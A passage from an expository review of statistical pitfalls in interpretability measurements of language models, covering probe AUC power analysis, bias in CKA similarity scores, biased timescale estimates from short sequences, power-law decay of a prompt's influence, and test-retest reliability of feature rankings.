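√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 · n₊ · n₋))

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test items. With 50 of each, the standard deviation is 0.058, and an AUC must reach about 0.60 to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. A probe whose true AUC is 0.60 would therefore go undetected about half the time.

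In September 2026, Hai and Li extended this calculation into a theory of probes for social bias. They treat the activations for two groups, such as sentences about men and sentences about women, as two clusters whose centres are s standard deviations apart. Only a share α of the texts mentions the attribute. The rest lie midway between the clusters and say nothing about the label. The best AUC any probe can reach is then

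α² · Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) · Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms correspond to pairs in which both texts mention the attribute, pairs in which one does, and pairs in which neither does, where the ranking is a guess.

If every text mentions the attribute, the AUC exceeds 0.997 once the separation s reaches 4. Hai and Li tested six language models for gender, race, religion and age, and all 24 combinations scored 1.000. The estimated separations ranged from about 8 to 40, so models that differ greatly can have the same AUC of 1.000. When only 30% of the texts mentioned the attribute, the formula gave about 0.755 for every combination, and the measured AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.73. The same model could therefore seem saturated with gender information or only moderately affected, depending on the test sentences.

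The theory also gives a detectability frontier, the smallest share α that a test with n texts can detect. For weak signals it is

α\* ≈ 2.05 · (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

where z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% significance level and z₂ is 0 for a 50% chance of detection or 0.84 for 80%. For strongly separated clusters, s drops out. With 300 texts, the frontier is then about 6% for a 50% chance of detection and 9% for 80%. These are limits for an ideal probe. On synthetic data, probes that had to learn from a limited sample needed α to be 2 to 2.5 times as large.

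Hai and Li recommend using a power analysis to plan an audit. The auditor chooses in advance the smallest effect that would matter, counts how many texts mention the attribute, and calculates the sample size needed. If 5% of texts mention the attribute and the clusters are far apart, the formula gives about 870 test texts for an 80% chance of detection. If a probe fails on a smaller sample, the verdict should be "underpowered", not "unbiased". A more flexible probe is unlikely to help. Across 72 comparisons at 300 texts, small neural networks had a median AUC 0.015 lower than linear probes.

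Cross-validation requires a larger sample because predictions from different folds share training labels, which makes the combined AUC vary more than the formula predicts. On pure noise, its standard deviation was 17% to 31% higher than the formula's. Hai and Li add 40% to the formula's standard deviation to be safe, which nearly doubles the sample to about 1,700. Treating five random splits of one dataset as five independent studies gave false positives in at least 22% of trials. This is the same mistake as dividing a bootstrap standard error by the square root of the number of resamples.

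The formula assumes that texts without the attribute contain no information about the label. Hai and Li guaranteed this by labelling those texts at random, but ordinary text can contain such information without mentioning the attribute. In all six models, a linear probe could perfectly distinguish stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones using the activations for supposedly neutral sentences about occupations. An auditor who counts only explicit mentions would therefore underestimate the signal.

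### Subtracting surface differences

Two sets of texts can differ in ways unrelated to the property under study, such as length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted, before a model wrote a program, whether the program would pass its tests. The probe's AUC was 0.881, and removing everything in the activations that varied linearly with prompt length lowered it only to 0.842. This rules out prompt length as the main explanation, but not topic or other differences between the prompts.

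Braun proposed a broader control in August 2026, for probes meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The control has two parts:

1. Run the whole procedure with random labels. A result above chance means that information is leaking between training and test data.
2. Train the strongest available classifier on surface differences between the suspect questions and a comparison set. Its inputs include the average of the token vectors before the first layer, short letter sequences, counts of words and digits, and how probable the text is under an unrelated model.

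Excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of this surface classifier. Its size depends on how many surface features the researcher includes, so it can misstate what the model adds. In simulations without contamination, a test based on the largest excess at any layer gave false positives 3% of the time with 96 surface features and almost 99% of the time with 1,200. With 1,200 features, the surface classifier had more weights to fit from the same data, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe's apparent excess grew.

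Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The test gives the layers weights that sum to zero, so the surface classifier's accuracy, which is the same for every layer, cancels out. Surface differences can also become easier or harder to decode in deeper layers. To correct for this, Braun subtracts the layer-by-layer accuracy of a probe that separates two halves of the comparison set, neither of which the model should have seen.

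On real models, this correction had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation test, so the full uncertainty was 1.6 to 1.9 times what the test assumed. Using the full uncertainty raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method also failed to detect contamination in models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, so a negative result may be only weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

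### Similarity between two representations

Researchers also compare two networks' activations as a whole, without naming a property to decode. A common score for this is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The researcher gives both networks the same n inputs and subtracts each unit's average activation. For the first network, a table K contains the dot product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, and a table L does the same for the second. Then

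CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with each sum running over all pairs, including each input paired with itself. A score of 1 means that the two tables are proportional, so both networks place the inputs in the same arrangement. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change the score.

Unrelated representations ought to score 0, but with few inputs and many dimensions they can score close to 1. Suppose both networks produce p independent random numbers per input. The diagonal entries of each table are squared lengths, which are about p whatever the network represents. They contribute about np² to the numerator, while the other products cancel on average. Each sum in the denominator is about np² + n²p, so CKA is roughly p/(p + n). An approximation in Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological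 and Artificial Neural Networks*, gives p/(p + n + 1) when the two networks have equal dimensions:

| Inputs | Dimensions | Expected CKA of unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 768 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 4,096 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 768 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 768 | 0.07 |

Real activations usually vary along fewer directions than they have dimensions, so the bias is often smaller than this, but it can still dominate a result. When Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain recordings, shuffling which recording belonged to which image barely changed the ordinary CKA score.

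The debiased estimator leaves out the comparison of each input with itself. Let K̃ and L̃ be the tables of dot products before centring, with zeros on the diagonal, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be their row sums. Then

H(K, L) = [Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (Σkᵢ)(Σlᵢ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σkᵢlᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L))

The last two terms inside the brackets provide the centring without reintroducing the bias. Unrelated data now score about 0, sometimes slightly below. On the brain recordings, the debiased score was near zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly matched scans.

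"Debiased" is not quite accurate, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased, even though H itself is unbiased when the units are fixed. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They recommend a squared distance, H(K, K) + H(L, L) − 2H(K, L), which can be estimated without bias after a further correction for sampled units. They suggest estimating its uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples inputs and units together. The bootstrap is unreliable when the distance is close to zero, where a permutation test is safer.

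The debiased score has the opposite problem when a study samples only some of a network's units: it is too low, as *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows. If both representations have an effective dimension of γ and the study samples Q units from each, the score is approximately the true CKA divided by 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. With γ = 300 and Q = 200, two perfectly aligned representations would score 0.40. Brain recordings always have this problem, but a study of one particular layer can avoid it by using every unit.

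*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses debiased CKA as its main score because adding noise or shuffling the data raised ordinary CKA. The correction also matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. Part of the evidence for it was that CKA between image models and language models rises with the language model's ability. Larger models have more dimensions, so ordinary CKA would tend to rise even if their representations did not converge.

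Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, retested the claim with 1,024 images and their captions and 204 pairs of models. They shuffled the captions repeatedly to find τ, the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and then rescaled:

calibrated score = max((score − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Not all of the drop comes from dimensionality, because the shuffles also corrected for reporting only the best-matching pair of layers. Some of it could come from the calibration itself, which sets every score below τ to zero and so erases weak but real similarities.

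Another score measures the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. For unrelated data, its expected value is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the number of dimensions. Its correlation with model ability stayed near 0.85 after the same calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

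## Timescales estimated from finite sequences

Probes and similarity scores treat each activation as a separate data point. A timescale describes how long an activation stays related to its own past, and researchers usually estimate it from the autocorrelation. For an activation x with true mean μ and variance σ², the autocorrelation at a lag of k tokens is

ρ(k) = E[(x(t) − μ)(x(t + k) − μ)] / σ²

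The autocorrelation ρ(k) equals 1 at lag 0. If it decays exponentially, as ρ(k) = e^(−k/τ), the timescale τ is the number of tokens after which it has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%.

The simplest process with this property is a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value keeps a fraction φ of the previous deviation from the mean and adds fresh noise:

x(t) − μ = φ · (x(t − 1) − μ) + noise

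A first-order autoregressive process with coefficient φ has autocorrelation φᵏ at lag k, so its timescale is τ = −1/ln φ. With φ = 0.95, the timescale is 19.5 tokens. Real activations are more complicated, but comparing an estimate with the known timescale of this process gives the estimator's error.

### Why short sequences give short timescales

The true mean μ is unknown in practice, so researchers usually replace it with the average of the sequence they are analysing. A slowly varying activation may stay above μ for most of a 128-token sequence. The sequence's average is then too high, and subtracting it removes part of the slow variation that the timescale is supposed to measure.

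For φ = 0.95 and 128 tokens, the variance of the sequence average is about 0.26σ². Subtracting the average lowers the measured covariance by roughly this amount at every lag, including lag 0, so the measured autocorrelation is roughly

(φᵏ − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26)

At lag 20, the measured autocorrelation is about 0.13, while the true value is 0.36. The measured curve falls below 1/e at about lag 12 and turns negative after about lag 26, although the true autocorrelation is positive at every lag.

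A standard approximation for the bias of the estimated coefficient φ̂, from a sequence of n tokens, is

average of φ̂ − φ ≈ −(1 + 3φ)/n

*Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue, 2020) gives this formula for exact maximum-likelihood estimates, so fitting the autoregressive model directly to the data doesn't avoid the bias. Estimating the mean accounts for (1 + φ)/n of the bias. The remaining 2φ/n would be there even if the mean were known, because the estimator divides by an estimated variance.

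With φ = 0.95 and n = 128, the bias is −3.85/128 = −0.030. The average estimate is 0.920, which corresponds to a timescale of 12.0 tokens instead of 19.5. With n = 1,024, the bias is −0.0038 and the timescale comes out at 18.1. The same calculation for other timescales gives:

| True timescale (tokens) | From 128-token sequences | From 1,024-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 19.5 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
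| 50 | 19.3 | 41.8 |
| 100 | 23.9 | 71.8 |

The formula is rough when the timescale is close to the sequence length, so the figure of 23.9 is only a guide. Still, the table shows how the estimates bunch together. Two units with timescales of 50 and 100 tokens differ by a factor of two, but in 128-token sequences they appear to differ by about a quarter. Spitzner, Dehning and colleagues (2020), in *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity*, derive a simpler version for long timescales:

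estimated τ / true τ ≈ 1 / (1 + 4τ/n)

Under this approximation the estimate never exceeds n/4, or 32 tokens for 128-token sequences, however long the true timescale is.

Averaging over many short sequences doesn't remove the bias, because each sequence has the same bias. Averaging the coefficients from 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens would give a timescale of about 12.0, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11.9 to 12.1. Resampling whole sequences, a form of block bootstrap, would reproduce this narrow interval, which excludes the true value of 19.5.

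The bias can also create a difference where there is none. Suppose a researcher measures one unit on chat messages of 128 tokens and on source files of 1,024 tokens, and φ is 0.95 in both. The estimated timescales are 12 and 18, so the unit seems to retain information 50% longer when the model reads code. Cutting the files into 128-token pieces would remove the false difference, but both estimates would be too low. When all sequences have the same length, the bias shrinks the gaps between timescales but keeps their order, so a trend such as the growth of autocorrelation with depth in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* could still appear despite the bias.

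### Correcting the bias by simulation

For a process known to be first-order autoregressive, a researcher can solve the bias formula for φ:

corrected φ = (n · φ̂ + 1) / (n − 3)

The linear correction brings an estimate of 0.920 from 128 tokens back to 0.950. Sørbye and colleagues consider such corrections too inaccurate for series of fewer than about 50 points. They instead simulated 10,000 series for each of 191 true coefficients and fitted a curve that predicts the true coefficient from the estimated one.

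With 30 points, the curve reduced the average bias from −0.037 to −0.0004 and left the typical total error almost unchanged (0.171 before, 0.174 after). With 15 points, it reduced the bias from −0.080 to −0.0015, but the variance rose so much that the total error grew from 0.263 to 0.286. Sørbye and colleagues measured the error for one series at a time. A study that averages over thousands of sequences has little variance left, so removing the bias matters much more.

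Converting φ to a timescale magnifies the extra variance. An error of 0.01 in φ changes the timescale by about 1.6 tokens when φ is 0.92 and by about 4 tokens when φ is 0.95.

Many signals have several timescales or an oscillation, and then no simple bias formula exists. Zeraati, Engel and Levina (2022), in *A flexible Bayesian framework for unbiased estimation of timescales*, tested the usual method on three artificial signals whose timescales they had set themselves:

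- a continuous-time version of the autoregressive process, called an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, with a timescale of 20 milliseconds;
- the same kind of process with a timescale of 60 milliseconds, plus an oscillation at 2 cycles per second;
- random spikes, like those of a neuron, whose rate combined two processes with timescales of 5 and 80 milliseconds.

Each dataset had 500 one-second trials. The autocorrelation was averaged over the trials and fitted with a curve, and the whole procedure was repeated 500 times. The fits did not recover the true timescales for any of the three signals, even though they used the mathematically correct formula and, for the second signal, were given the oscillation frequency. Fitting the power spectrum, which describes the signal by frequency, produced the same bias, and the estimates also changed with the range of frequencies fitted.

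Their correction gives simulated data the same bias as the real data:

1. Choose a model that can generate the signal, such as a mixture of Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes with one component per timescale, and add oscillations or noise if the data seem to need them.
2. Draw candidate timescales from a wide range.
3. Simulate a dataset from them with the same number of trials, trial length, mean and variance as the real one.
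4. Compute the autocorrelation of the simulated data exactly as for the real data, and measure the squared distance between the two curves.
5. Keep the candidate if the distance is below a threshold, and continue until there are 500 accepted candidates.
6. Lower the threshold to the first quartile of the accepted distances, draw new candidates near the accepted ones, and repeat.
7. Stop when only 0.3% of candidates pass. The accepted values approximate the range of timescales compatible with the data, and their peak is the estimate.

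The simulation method compares the biased autocorrelation of the real data with equally biased autocorrelations of simulated data, so the bias largely cancels. Its estimates were 20.2 milliseconds for the first signal, 60.5 for the second, and 4.7 and 80 for the third. On recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, whose true timescales are unknown, direct fitting gave 5 and 57 milliseconds and the simulation method gave 8 and 70. Data simulated with timescales of 8 and 70 milliseconds matched the recorded autocorrelation more closely.

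The main drawback is the amount of computation required. At an acceptance rate of 0.3%, the last round alone needs about 167,000 simulated datasets. The method also needs a plausible model of the signal, and with little data it may not show whether one timescale or two fits better.

Zeraati, Engel and Levina therefore provide a quicker check, in which researchers simulate data with the directly fitted timescale, fit those data in the same way, and measure how far the estimate drops. They warn that the drop can be smaller than the real bias. In the 128-token example, the estimated timescale of 12.0 tokens was 7.5 too low, but data simulated with that timescale would give about 8.6, a drop of only 3.4. Adding back the drop would give only 15.3 tokens. Making the same correction to φ instead of τ comes closer, giving 0.949, or 19.2 tokens, because the bias in φ changes much less with the true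 value.

### One mean for all sequences

Zeraati, Engel and Levina traced most of the bias to error in each trial's mean and found that using the true mean nearly eliminated it. Researchers can approximate the true mean by averaging over all sequences. Spitzner and colleagues' toolbox can either compute a separate mean and autocorrelation for each trial and then average the autocorrelations, or subtract a single pooled mean from every trial.

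In their simulations, with 50 trials per measurement, the pooled mean gave accurate timescales once each trial was about ten times as long as the timescale, and they recommend that length as a minimum. A researcher who uses separate means needs much longer trials, because by their approximation the estimate at that length would still be 29% too low.

Using a pooled mean assumes that every trial has the same expected activity. Suppose a unit in a language model responds partly to the topic of a document and partly to the last few words. Its average activity then differs between documents, and these differences make up, say, 20% of its total variance. With a pooled mean, the autocorrelation levels off near 0.20, even if the rest of the unit's activity changes within five tokens. Subtracting a separate mean for each document removes the effect of topic from the measurement.

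The right result depends on the estimand. The topic should count when measuring how long the unit carries any information about the document, but not when measuring how quickly the unit fluctuates within a document. Spitzner and colleagues suggest computing both versions. If the two estimates agree, the sequences are probably long enough. If they disagree, the cause could be short sequences or real differences between sequences.

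### Drifting activations and shared means

An autocorrelation depends only on the lag if the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same at every position. Language model activations are often not stationary. According to *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), *Priors in Time* (2026) found that correlations between a model's internal states vary across a sequence. A single timescale for a unit then averages over positions that behave differently, and it may change with longer texts.

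Drift can also be mistaken for memory. If a unit's activation rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a sequence, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.29 added, the rise and the noise contribute equal variance. The autocorrelation at short lags is then about 0.5, although the unit carries no information from one token to the next except position. Averaging the activation at each position over many sequences and subtracting that average removes the drift. Zeraati, Engel and Levina did the equivalent with the monkey recordings, where activity followed a slow trend after the start of each trial. The averaging should be easier with language models, because researchers can run as many texts as they like.

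Some studies compare whole activation vectors using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. If nobody subtracts the mean vector first, the similarity of two distant positions settles near

squared length of the mean / average squared length of a vector

When the mean activation accounts for 60% of the average squared length, the similarity between activations levels off near 0.6 even for unrelated positions. This plateau comes from the mean, which all activations share, but it can be mistaken for very long memory. Failing to subtract the mean therefore makes information seem to last too long. Subtracting a mean estimated from the same short sequence causes the opposite error, so information seems to fade too soon.

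### Comparing two runs instead

*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* compared LSTM runs that had different openings but the same later words. This comparison did not require a mean, because anything the shared words contributed equally to both runs cancelled out. The design is still useful, although the networks are obsolete.

How long a change in the input affects a unit is different from how long the unit's activity stays autocorrelated. A review of brain research, *Neural timescales from a computational perspective* (Zeraati, Levina and colleagues, 2024), separates intrinsic timescales, which describe spontaneous fluctuations, from response timescales, which describe how activity follows a stimulus or task. Both get longer from sensory to higher areas of the cortex, but they are not correlated at the level of single neurons. A unit in a language model might likewise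 have a high autocorrelation because the text stays on one topic, even if changing the start of the text has no lasting effect on the unit.

### Learned timescales near 1,000 tokens

Luo and colleagues built the timescale into a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder treats each token separately. Theirs gives every feature a running state that keeps a fraction λ of its previous value and adds new activity a:

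state(t) = λ · state(t − 1) + (1 − λ) · a(t)

Training fits λ for each feature so that the states together reconstruct the model's activations as well as possible. Without new activity, a state decays with a timescale of −1/ln λ tokens. λ is capped at 0.999, which allows timescales of up to about 1,000 tokens, but the training sequences are only 256 tokens long and every state resets to zero at the start of each one.

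The training sequences are 256 tokens long, so they provide no evidence about whether a state should last longer than that. With λ at its cap, which corresponds to a timescale of about 1,000 tokens, a signal keeps 77% of its strength after 256 tokens, so the feature behaves almost like a running total within a training sequence. The data can distinguish this from a timescale of 100 tokens, at which 8% would remain. But a learned timescale of 1,000 tokens is extrapolated from the first 256 tokens by assuming exponential decay, and the true decay could speed up or slow down later.

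Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that the coefficients reflect the data. They report similar distributions of λ for different training lengths, model sizes and random initialisations, although a distribution can stay the same while individual features change places. They also measured persistence separately, in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they took the component of the model's activation along the feature's direction and calculated

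persistence at lag k = (average k tokens after the feature fires − overall average) / (average when it fires − overall average)

When Luo and colleagues sorted the features into five groups by λ, the groups with higher λ had more persistence at all lags. The formula's overall average is taken across all evaluated tokens, so differences between documents count as persistence. A comparison with shuffled text helps separate these differences from persistence within a document. When the researchers joined sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence coherent but removes the common topic, persistence decayed faster. Some of the apparent memory in ordinary text therefore depends on the document staying coherent.

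Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent had read, then applied it up to 350 tokens later, beyond the 256-token training length. The 1% of features with the highest λ retained a clearer signal than the fast features or those of ordinary autoencoders. This is evidence that the high-λ features as a group persist beyond 256 tokens, but it doesn't validate any particular λ, because the same features may also have fired again in the later text.

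### How fast a prompt's influence fades

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, October 2026) applied the two-run design to transformers. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and measured the prompt offset, which is the difference between the two runs' activations t tokens after the prompt. The offset decayed approximately as a power law, t^(−α), so it has no single timescale. With α = 0.5, for example, the offset halves between tokens 10 and 40 and again between tokens 40 and 160.

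If a head spreads its attention evenly, a prompt of P tokens receives a share P/(P + t), which eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, giving an exponent of 1. Later tokens can also relay information about the prompt, which slows the decay. Xiang proves that, for a common type of transformer with L layers and under mild conditions on its activations, the offset is at most a constant times P(log t)^(L−1)/t. In trained networks the constant is too large for the bound to usefully limit the offset at the text lengths tested, so the exponents below are purely measurements.

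The signal that Xiang tracked is the part of the offset that all continuations share. The obvious estimate is to average the offset over the n continuations and square the result, but squaring a noisy average makes it too large:

average of (estimated mean offset)² = (true mean offset)² + variance/n

The extra term makes the decay look too slow because it matters most late in the text, when the true offset is small. Suppose the true mean offset falls from 1 to 0.1 between tokens 16 and 1,024, an exponent of 0.55. If the offset has a standard deviation of 0.4 across 8 continuations, the extra term is 0.16/8 = 0.02. The squared signal then appears to fall from 1.02 to 0.03 instead of from 1 to 0.01, and the estimated exponent is 0.42. Adding more prompt pairs would not reduce this bias, because the term depends on the number of continuations per pair.

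Xiang corrected this by multiplying offsets from different continuations and never squaring one:

corrected signal = Σ Δₐ · Δ_b / (n(n − 1)), summed over all ordered pairs with a ≠ b

Here Δₐ is one coordinate of the offset under continuation a. The errors in Δₐ and Δ_b are independent, so their product averages to zero. The full score divides each product ΔₐΔ_b by that coordinate's variance across continuations and averages over coordinates. Debiased CKA uses the same idea by leaving out each input's comparison with itself.

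A second bias came from the labels on the time axis. Xiang averaged the activations over windows of 16 tokens, ending at tokens 16, 32, 64 and so on up to 1,024, and labelled each window by its last token. The first window is centred at about token 8.5, so the label "16" almost doubles its position, while the label "1,024" is close to the last window's centre. This compresses the time axis and makes the decay look steeper. Using only the first and last windows, an exponent of 0.65 would be estimated as 0.75. In the real data, switching from end labels to centre labels lowered the fitted exponents by 0.05 to 0.10. The 95% intervals in the main results extend at most 0.06 either side and would not have accounted for this error.

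With both corrections, the exponents for prompts from public text collections were:

| Model | First layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Last layer measured, untrained | Last layer measured, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Each figure averages four kinds of prompt pair: one word changed, a paraphrase, a translation, and two unrelated sentences, with 100 pairs of each kind and 8 continuations per pair. Training made the prompt's influence fade faster, and the differences in the last layers were several times larger than the labelling error. In the last measured layer of Pythia-160m, a 64-fold increase in t shrank the offset to about 22% in the untrained model and 6% in the trained one. The size of the change to the prompt hardly affected the rate, and in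 the trained model the exponent was 0.69 for a single changed word and 0.70 for unrelated sentences.

Xiang also tested whether the shrinking share of attention causes the decay, by raising the attention scores on the prompt enough to offset the shrinkage. The exponent in layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m fell from 0.65 to 0.25. The change also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) by 16%. In a control, an equally strong boost to the first words of the continuation raised perplexity by 10% but lowered the exponent only to 0.53, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

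### What Xiang's corrections do not reach

An earlier set of results still has the squaring bias because the runs did not record the products needed to correct it. This set uses 20 hand-written scenes, each with 16 continuations. Xiang states that its late exponents are too low and treats the results from public text as the reference. The only exponents for Pythia-410m come from the uncorrected set. In the last measured layer, they rise from 0.35 to 0.60 with training. A preliminary check, which also used hand-written scenes, found that text written by the model gives the same exponents as human text to within 0.1.

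The size of the remaining bias is hard to judge. For layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m, the corrected and uncorrected exponents are both 0.66. But the hand-written prompts are shorter and their continuations longer, so other differences could be hiding the bias.

The decay in trained Qwen2.5-0.5B slowed near the end of 2,048-token texts. The squaring bias would also cause a slowdown there, but the correction ruled it out as the explanation, because the slowdown was the same with the corrected signal. In the first layer, Xiang traced the slowdown to attention that oscillates by about 30% around the expected 1/t curve.

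The exponent also depends on what the researcher averages. Offsets that point in different directions under different continuations cancel in the shared signal, but not when their squares are averaged. With squared offsets, Xiang found exponents of 0.52 to 0.57 in layers 6 to 11 of trained Pythia-160m, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for the shared signal. Some of the apparent fading therefore comes from changes in the offset's direction rather than its size. Shuffling the continuation's sentences also lowered the exponents in the deeper layers of trained Pythia-1b by 0.09 to 0.18.

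Even for an unbiased signal, the estimated exponent depends on sequence length if the decay isn't an exact power law. In layer 11 of untrained Pythia-160m, the exponent between neighbouring windows rose from 0.21 early in the text to 0.53 late in it, so a longer measurement would have given a higher overall exponent. The Qwen measurements run to 2,048 tokens and the corrected Pythia ones to 1,024, which makes small differences between the two families hard to interpret.

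## Whether the same measurement repeated gives the same score

A measurement can have little bias and a narrow confidence interval and still be useless for ranking. Researchers often want to know which attention head matters most or which autoencoder feature has the clearest meaning. For that, repeating the measurement must put the heads or features in roughly the same order. Psychologists face the same problem with people. They test a group twice, some weeks apart, and call the agreement between the two sets of scores test-retest reliability.

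A researcher can repeat an interpretability measurement by scoring the same features again with new examples, by retraining the sparse autoencoder that produced the features, or by retraining the network under study. A score may stay similar with new examples but change after either kind of retraining.

### The intraclass correlation by hand

The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

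ICC = variance between items / total variance

The items are people in psychology and features, heads or neurons here. An ICC of 1 means that repeated scores agree perfectly. At 0, one score is no help in predicting the next. The following scores are invented:

| Feature | First run | Second run | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | +3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | +1 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | +3 |
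| D | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | +1 |

The total variance has three parts:

- **Error.** The changes have a variance of 1.33 around their mean of 2. Each change contains the errors of two scores, so the error variance of one score is half that, 0.67.
- **Features.** The four averages have a variance of 5.67. Half the error variance, 0.33, is still in them, which leaves 5.33.
- **Runs.** The mean score rose from 5 to 7. Two means that far apart have a variance of 2, of which error contributes a quarter of 0.67, leaving 1.83.

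An ICC for consistency excludes the shift between runs and is 5.33/(5.33 + 0.67) = 0.89. An ICC for absolute agreement counts the shift as disagreement, which lowers it to 5.33/(5.33 + 0.67 + 1.83) = 0.68. Consistency is enough for ranking features within one run, but absolute agreement matters when comparing a score with one from another paper or with a fixed threshold.

A third version, the one-way ICC, suits designs in which the first run for one feature has nothing in particular in common with the first run for another, such as when every feature is scored on fresh random samples. It treats any difference between a feature's scores as noise, and is 0.64 here.

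The one-way ICC estimates a share of variance, but the estimate can be negative. The formula subtracts the variance that noise alone would produce in the features' averages from the actual variance of those averages. If the true ICC is near zero, chance can make the estimate slightly negative. A shift between runs that affects every feature can also make it negative. If each score in the second run were 3 points higher, the order of the features would not change and consistency would still be 0.89, but the variance within features would rise to 13. If all of that were independent noise, the averages would be expected to have a variance of 6.5. Their actual variance would still be 5.67, so the one-way ICC would be −0.07.

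### Split halves and weakened correlations

Researchers who have only one set of data can split it in two, score every item on each half and correlate the results. This split-half correlation r is too low as an estimate of reliability, because each score uses half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects it:

reliability with m times the data = m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

With m = 2, a split-half correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.67. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used this method on people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images look. They split 25 raters at random into groups of 12 and 13, correlated the groups' average ratings, repeated this 20 times and applied the correction.

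Split halves can make a measurement look too reliable because they share so many conditions. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) estimated how quickly people can cancel a planned response. Comparing odd and even trials within a session gave reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.89, while comparing sessions three weeks apart gave 0.36 and 0.49. Two halves of a set of prompts usually share their templates and their rule for corrupting names, so the split-half reliability of a head's patching effect does not show whether the effect would be similar with new templates or another corruption.

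Unreliable scores also weaken correlations with other measurements, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two measurements each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between the quantities they measure appears as 0.4. *CIRCUS* reports a correlation of 0.29 between an edge's stability and its ablation effect, but the true correlation could be higher because both measurements may be noisy. It would be 0.58 if both had a reliability of 0.5, although nobody has measured their reliability.

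Attenuation also raises the sample size a study needs. For a true correlation of 0.5, Hedge and colleagues calculate that 29 participants are enough if both measures are perfectly reliable, and 84 if each has a reliability of 0.6. They warn that published correlations can still be too high on average, because noise sometimes inflates a correlation and journals favour significant results.

### Strong effects that rank poorly

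The "reliability paradox" described by Hedge and colleagues comes from two meanings of "reliable". Experimenters call an effect reliable if it appears in nearly every study, which is easiest when everyone shows it to about the same degree. Researchers who study individual differences call a measure reliable if it ranks people in the same order each time, which is hard when people barely differ because a small error is enough to reorder them.

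One of their tasks asks people to report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. People answer more slowly when the surrounding arrows point the other way, and the task is meant to measure this slowdown. In the first group of students, reaction times had an ICC of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the slowdown had an ICC of 0.40. The slowdown's ICC was lower even though its measurement error, 15 milliseconds, was smaller than that of either reaction time, because subtracting one time from the other removed most of the variation between people. Someone who is slow in one condition is usually slow in the other.

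If two scores have equal variances, the reliability of their difference is

(average reliability − correlation between the scores) / (1 − correlation between the scores)

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.7 and their correlation is 0.5, their difference has a reliability of (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Probe selectivity is such a difference, the accuracy on a real task minus the accuracy on a control task, so rankings of layers by selectivity could be much less stable than rankings by either accuracy. Patching effects are also differences, but when a researcher compares heads on the same prompts, every head has the same baseline, so subtracting it doesn't change the variation between heads.

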